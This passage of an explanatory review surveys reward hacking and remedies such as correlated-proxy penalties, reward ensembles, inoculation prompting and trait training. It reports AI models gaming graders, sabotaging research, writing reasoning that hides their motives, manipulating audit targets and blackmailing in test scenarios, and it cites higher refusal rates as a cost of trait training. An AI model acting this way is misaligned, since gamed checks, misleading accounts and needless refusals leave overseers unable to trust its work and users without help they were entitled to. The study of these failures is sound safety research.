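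Reward-seeking alone doesn't easily explain this, since sabotaging a research project earned the model no reward. A likelier explanation is that in the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning, people who cheat also tend to deceive and do harm. Training that makes cheating more common may then make deception and harm more common too, as with "Alice" and her refusals. In support of this, when the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but the other misconduct largely disappeared.

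The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks on which cheating was possible, so the experiment shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often models learn to do so in ordinary training. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

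*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports similar effects outside Anthropic's training systems. One of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo that had learned about cheating from synthetic documents. Some runs with such documents produced misconduct more often than runs that explained the cheating in the prompt, but the prompted runs produced more of the extreme examples. Olmo models can therefore pick up wider misconduct from learned cheating. This is compatible with the replication on Olmo 3, which found no reward-seeking after ordinary reinforcement learning, because the models in that replication had gone through their developers' normal process, while the misaligned models had learned how to cheat before training.

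Misconduct was also more common in runs where the model reasoned about its cheating than in runs with an added penalty. This fits the explanation that a model generalises from how it interprets its own behaviour, since a model that describes its action as cheating has more basis for linking it to other kinds of misconduct. The post suggests that a similar process in commercial training could contribute to written reasoning that doesn't reflect why a model acts as it does. A developer who relied on that reasoning might miss the cheating that training had reinforced.

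## Which changes to the reward, environment or training reduce exploitation?

Each proposed cause of reward hacking suggests a remedy. If a policy finds exploits by drifting away from the behaviour that the proxy scores correctly, keeping it close to that behaviour should help. Repairing the tests should help if a model learns to cheat because its tests are flawed. A remedy that works is evidence for the cause it removes, but the evidence is weaker when an experiment changes several things at once, as many do.

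### Staying where the proxy is reliable

When people drive in ordinary ways, faster traffic means shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of correlation to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

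This definition doesn't count training on the negative of the true reward as reward hacking. Such training is harmful, but the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. The definition also excludes policies that end up mediocre but still better than the base policy. It allows the proxy and true rewards to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

The one-state kitchen robot example shows that a proxy can correlate highly with the true reward under the base policy and still produce a worse policy when optimised. The true reward is 4 for tidying and 0 for hiding or waiting, while the proxy gives 4 for tidying and 5 for hiding. Suppose the base policy tidies 50 percent of the time, hides 1 percent and waits 49 percent. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.97, but only because the base policy rarely hides. The policy with the highest proxy return always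 hides, and its true return is 0, compared with 2 for the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance by the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ η(s, a)² / η_base(s, a) − 1

Training then maximises

proxy return − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty. In the kitchen, σ is 2.01 and the factor in front of √χ² is 0.49:

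| Policy | Proxy return | χ² | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.05 | 0 | 0 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Always tidy | 4.00 | 1 | 0.49 | 3.51 | 4 |
| Always hide | 5.00 | 99 | 4.92 | 0.08 | 0 |

With the penalty, tidying ranks above hiding. The best mixture under the penalised proxy tidies about 96 percent of the time and hides 4 percent, which gives a true return of 3.84. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on how much the true return improves over the base policy.

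Chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours something the base policy rarely does. A policy that always hides has a KL divergence of only 4.6 from the base policy. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy could push its KL divergence towards zero by using rarer and more extreme outputs, but its χ² divergence would stay at about 100.

#### Why the penalty applies to occupancy

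Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities. For an agent that takes many steps, the size of these changes can be a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Suppose a robot chooses between the kitchen and the balcony on its first step and stays there for the other 99. Training then raises its probability of choosing the balcony from 1 to 100 percent. The KL divergence is 4.6 for that decision and zero for every later step, even though the robot now spends every episode in a place it almost never visited before.

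A harmless change in behaviour can produce a much larger KL divergence than a harmful one. If a robot used to grip with its left hand 90 percent of the time and now does so 10 percent of the time, the KL divergence is about 1.76 at each step. Over 100 steps that comes to about 176, even if the robot visits the same places and moves the same objects. A penalty on changes in where the robot goes would ignore the switch of hands but still catch a harmful change in its route.

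The distinction disappears for a language model that gives one answer per prompt, because its answers don't affect which prompts it receives. In that case, only the choice between chi-squared and KL divergence matters.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on occupancy with penalties on action probabilities in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and a language model trained with a reward model. Penalising occupancy led to a higher true return in all of them. In some, they struggled to find any penalty on action probabilities that prevented hacking and still allowed a meaningful improvement. Since the faulty proxies stayed the same, the result supports the idea that policies do badly by reaching situations where the proxy and true reward diverge.

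#### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many candidates for the true reward have the same correlation r with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever candidate gives it the lowest return.

To see what the worst one looks like, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, but a new policy may favour exactly the actions for which it is negative. If the new policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

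r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The first term is the gain expected from the correlation, and the second is the largest possible loss from the remainder. Subtracting g² from χ² excludes the part of the policy's change that simply follows the proxy. That part cannot cause a loss through the remainder, because the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use does not subtract g².

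In the kitchen example, this formula guarantees that always tidying raises the true return by at least 1.76, and the actual rise is 2. By the same formula, always hiding could lower the true return by 2, and it does.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in versions of the same four settings and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. Their policies had the best worst-case returns, as expected from policies trained for that, and did about as well as the alternatives on the true reward. A better test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic settings, the robust policies had higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations.

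The theory cannot limit how low the reward might be in states the base policy never visits, because the correlation gives no information about them. In practice, a neural network estimates how far the policy has moved from the base policy. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained by the earlier method still visited such states because this network had received too little training. Training it for longer reduced the visits. When policies did reach these states, the researchers excluded those runs from the returns and reported their frequency separately. The published returns therefore omit the behaviour that is most dangerous according to the theory.

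Developers also have to choose r. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments chose it using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. For their own experiments, they compared worst-case returns and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to find the best value.

### Allowing for error in the reward

Keeping the policy near its starting point discourages all unfamiliar outputs. A more selective approach is to estimate where the reward is unreliable, for example by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree.

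Combining the scores of several reward models can reduce exploitation. Suppose five models score a good answer 6, 5, 6, 5 and 6, and an exploit 9, 2, 3, 2 and 4. Training with only the first model would reinforce the exploit. But the good answer has the higher average, 5.6 to 4, and the higher minimum, 5 to 2, because the other four models don't share the first model's error. If all five learned from the same comparisons, in which better answers also happened to sound more confident, they may all overrate a confident answer by the same amount, and neither the average nor the minimum would correct the error.

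Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble of reward models in their language-model experiment, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The ensemble improved only slightly on the starting policy's true return, and its worst-case return was lower than the robust method's. They took the ensemble method from an earlier paper whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This suggests that the problem comes partly from errors peculiar to one reward model and partly from errors common to all of them.

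In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) has several networks estimate the long-run value of each action and several annotators rate its reward. The more the networks or the annotators disagree, the less the reward counts in training. Singha compared this method with nine other algorithms in grid environments and on simulated walking robots, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking in the grid environments. With 10 to 30 percent noise in the ratings, the method's safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the other algorithms rose steadily.

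The 93.6 percent figure is the best case, and the three annotators were simulated. The method also depends on the explicit assumption that the reward's error is likely to be large only where the measured uncertainty is large. An exploit can violate this assumption. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon so often that a set of value networks would soon have agreed on how many points each lap earned. They would have been correct, since the proxy did give those points, but their agreement would have been no evidence of whether the points reflected good racing. Similarly, people who see a robot's claw in front of a ball may all wrongly agree that it has grasped the ball.

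Discounting an uncertain reward can also make a risky action look better when the reward is negative. If the algorithm multiplies a risky action's uncertain reward of −10 by 0.2, the result is −2, which is better than a safe action's certain reward of −3. Subtracting an amount for uncertainty avoids this because it lowers the risky action's estimated reward whatever its sign.

### Changing the form of the reward

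#### A cost for known exploits

When designers know which exploits a robot uses, they can penalise each one. Osei did this for the cleaning robot that covered dirt with a rug, where potential-based shaping had not helped. Osei subtracted 2 from the training reward for each unit of dirt covered, and 2 for ending the episode with dirt still in the robot. Covering a square still earned 1, so its net reward was −1.

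| What happened to the four units of dirt | Trained on the proxy | Trained with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 2 | 0 |
| Delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Still in the robot at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 2 | 1 |

The covering stopped, as expected if the reward for it had been sustaining it. But the penalty was not the only change. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 recorded episodes of cleaning without the exploit. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot, even with the penalty in place. Removing the reward for an exploit does not show a robot how to do the job, and delivery takes a long sequence of steps that random exploration rarely completes.

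On this grid, the cost exactly equals the gap between proxy gain and deliveries. If a designer kept the robot's cost from exceeding a limit K in every episode, deliveries would therefore never fall short of the proxy gain by more than K. This is a stronger guarantee than most remedies offer, but subtracting the cost once from the proxy would have recovered the true reward. The method works so well because Osei already knew every way the proxy could differ from the true reward.

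#### Comparing two attempts

Rosu and Wang (2026) tested another change of form in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in October. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a language model that questions another model (the target) to find out whether it has hidden or harmful tendencies.

They first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation by itself. One measured how concerning the target's behaviour looked. The other used targets with a hidden behaviour written into their instructions, and gave each investigation a pass or fail. The auditors learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Auditors trained on the first reward pressured targets into confessing, and those trained on the second became aggressive and manipulative.

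Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This worked better. After three passes through the training data, the best auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, while Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, scored 68.0. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the judge did not reward realism separately. The auditor also came to rely on controlled experiments, varying one part of a scenario at a time to see how the target responded.

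A comparison is probably harder to exploit mainly because the judge sees two investigations of the same target side by side, and can notice that one established a fact and the other only asserted it. Comparison also cancels any bonus that the judge gives to both investigations, for instance for a dramatic tone, but an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of a group would cancel a shared bonus too.

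Even with the comparison, an auditor can do well by always reporting a problem if every target in training has hidden behaviour. To keep false alarms low, Rosu and Wang had to change the environment rather than the form of the reward. They included targets with no hidden behaviour, which made up half of the best auditor's training. Pairwise judging also has exploits of its own, as the stock opening line in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment suggests.

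### Repairing the tasks

The clearest test of whether flawed graders cause cheating is to change only the grader. The arithmetic experiment Gupta and Joshi describe did this, and the model's accuracy fell sharply when the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word "python".

Developers with thousands of tasks can rarely repair all of them, but repairing some can be enough to make training discourage cheating. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of its tasks when it works honestly, cheating passes on every flawed task and no others, and the model can't tell which tasks are flawed. If 30 percent of tasks are flawed, cheating on every task passes 30 percent of the time, which is more often than honest work, so training makes cheating more common. If the developer cuts the share of flawed tasks to 10 percent, cheating passes less often than honest work, so training makes cheating rarer.

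Removing two thirds of the flawed tasks helps much less if the model can recognise those that remain. The model takes longer to learn to cheat on them, but it has the same incentive to do so, because cheating on a flawed task still earns 1 and honest work 0.2, however few of these tasks remain.

A model that learns to exploit the remaining flaws may also start exploiting flaws it did not encounter in training. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some of the exploits in its set of coding problems and tested them on others. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated more on the unseen exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. The same remaining flaws could therefore cause more cheating in one model than in another.

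A developer might instead leave the tasks unchanged and remove examples of bad behaviour from the data a model learns to imitate. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this often works surprisingly poorly. The behaviours they examined included blackmail in an artificial test scenario and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. Apparently the remaining answers still carried the trait in a form the researchers could not identify.

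This result concerns imitation, where a model copies whatever the examples contain. In reinforcement learning, removing a flawed task also removes the reward for cheating on it, so filtering should work better. But filtering can't reliably undo a habit the model learned in earlier training. It also depends on finding the flaws, and even careful reviewers disagree about them.

### Changing what training teaches

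#### Inoculation prompting

Some cheating will probably survive any repair, and inoculation prompting is meant to limit what the model learns from it. During training, the developer includes an instruction in the prompt that allows or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction before using the model. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes 2025 research in which models instructed to misbehave in training were less likely to do so later without the instruction.

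Permitting cheating in the training prompt may reduce how much cheating carries over to ordinary prompts, because the instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour and training has less to change in the model itself. Suppose a model cheats 1 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, and training with that prompt raises this to 99 percent. The log-odds of cheating have to rise by 9.2. If the training prompt permits cheating, the model may already cheat 90 percent of the time at the start, so reaching 99 percent takes a rise of only 2.4. Even if that whole rise carried over to ordinary prompts, the model would cheat on only 10 percent of tasks there.

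The permission may also change what the cheating implies. This would explain why, in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, presenting the cheating as acceptable removed most of the other misconduct, even though the model still cheated and earned reward for it.

Inoculation leaves the exploit in place. The model still cheats during training instead of learning the task, and it may cheat again when a user's prompt resembles the training prompt. Developers also have to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to permit.

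#### Rewarding good conduct elsewhere

If bad conduct spreads from one kind of task to others, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2026. They generated conversations in 12 domains, including health and law, that called for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with one given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

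The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The most informative experiment for reward hacking used only health conversations for the added 5 percent of the training data. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score (higher is better) rose from 0.136 to 0.400. None of the added data concerned programming, and the other 95 percent was the same for both models.

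To separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations, the researchers trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten selected tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The difference therefore came from the reward. This fits the account in which training strengthens a whole pattern of conduct, as it did with "Alice" and her refusals, though here the pattern is a good one.

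Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, soon tried to repeat the result. They had no access to OpenAI's data, so they built their own with open tools and models. After 100 training steps with 512 answers each, GPT-OSS-20B improved on the traits in domains it had not trained on, did better on general alignment tests and resisted prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

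Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, or that newer models may have had less room for improvement. Either would limit the method for developers of the strongest models, who would need examples and grading criteria that call for better conduct than their models already show. A third possible reason is that some models generalise both good and bad conduct more widely than others. Cheating also spread to unseen exploits more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen models.

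Trait training also leaves the flawed graders in place. Making a model less inclined to cheat means it is less likely to use an exploit at first. This delays the exploit from becoming its dominant behaviour, but doesn't prevent it if training continues for long enough.

### What the remedies cost

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour discourages good discoveries as well as exploits. Suppose the kitchen robot's 1 percent action, instead of hiding, is a new and better way of tidying with a true reward of 5. The proxy is then exactly right, but a designer who doesn't know this and still assumes a correlation of 0.97 will apply the same penalty of 4.92 and steer the robot away from its best option. AlphaGo's famous move would have looked suspicious too, because it was unfamiliar. Stopping training early can also prevent good discoveries.

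Training a model on beneficial traits can make it refuse more requests. The OpenAI model trained this way refused or partly refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2 percent, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. The extra refusals don't explain its better scores, because it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the requests that both models answered. It also scored 30.5 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 23.4 percent for the model trained on ordinary data.

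Methods that keep a policy near its starting point also preserve that starting point's faults. For example, a kitchen robot's base policy might already hide items 60 percent of the time, tidy 20 percent and wait 20 percent, for a true return of 0.80. The correlation between proxy and true reward is still positive, at 0.05, so the definition and the guarantee both apply. With the penalty that corresponds to this correlation, the best policy hides items about 79 percent of the time and has a true return of 0.84. This improves on the base policy, as the theorem guarantees, but is far below the 4 that tidying would earn.

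Finally, most remedies add something else that training can exploit. The occupancy penalty relies on a network to estimate how far the policy has moved, so the policy gains whenever the network underestimates that distance. Pairwise comparison relies on a judge, and trait training relies on written criteria and another grader to apply them. Osei's cost covers the only two exploits possible on that grid, but in a real kitchen a robot might hide dirt from the sensor by pushing it behind the bin, which would not add to the cost.
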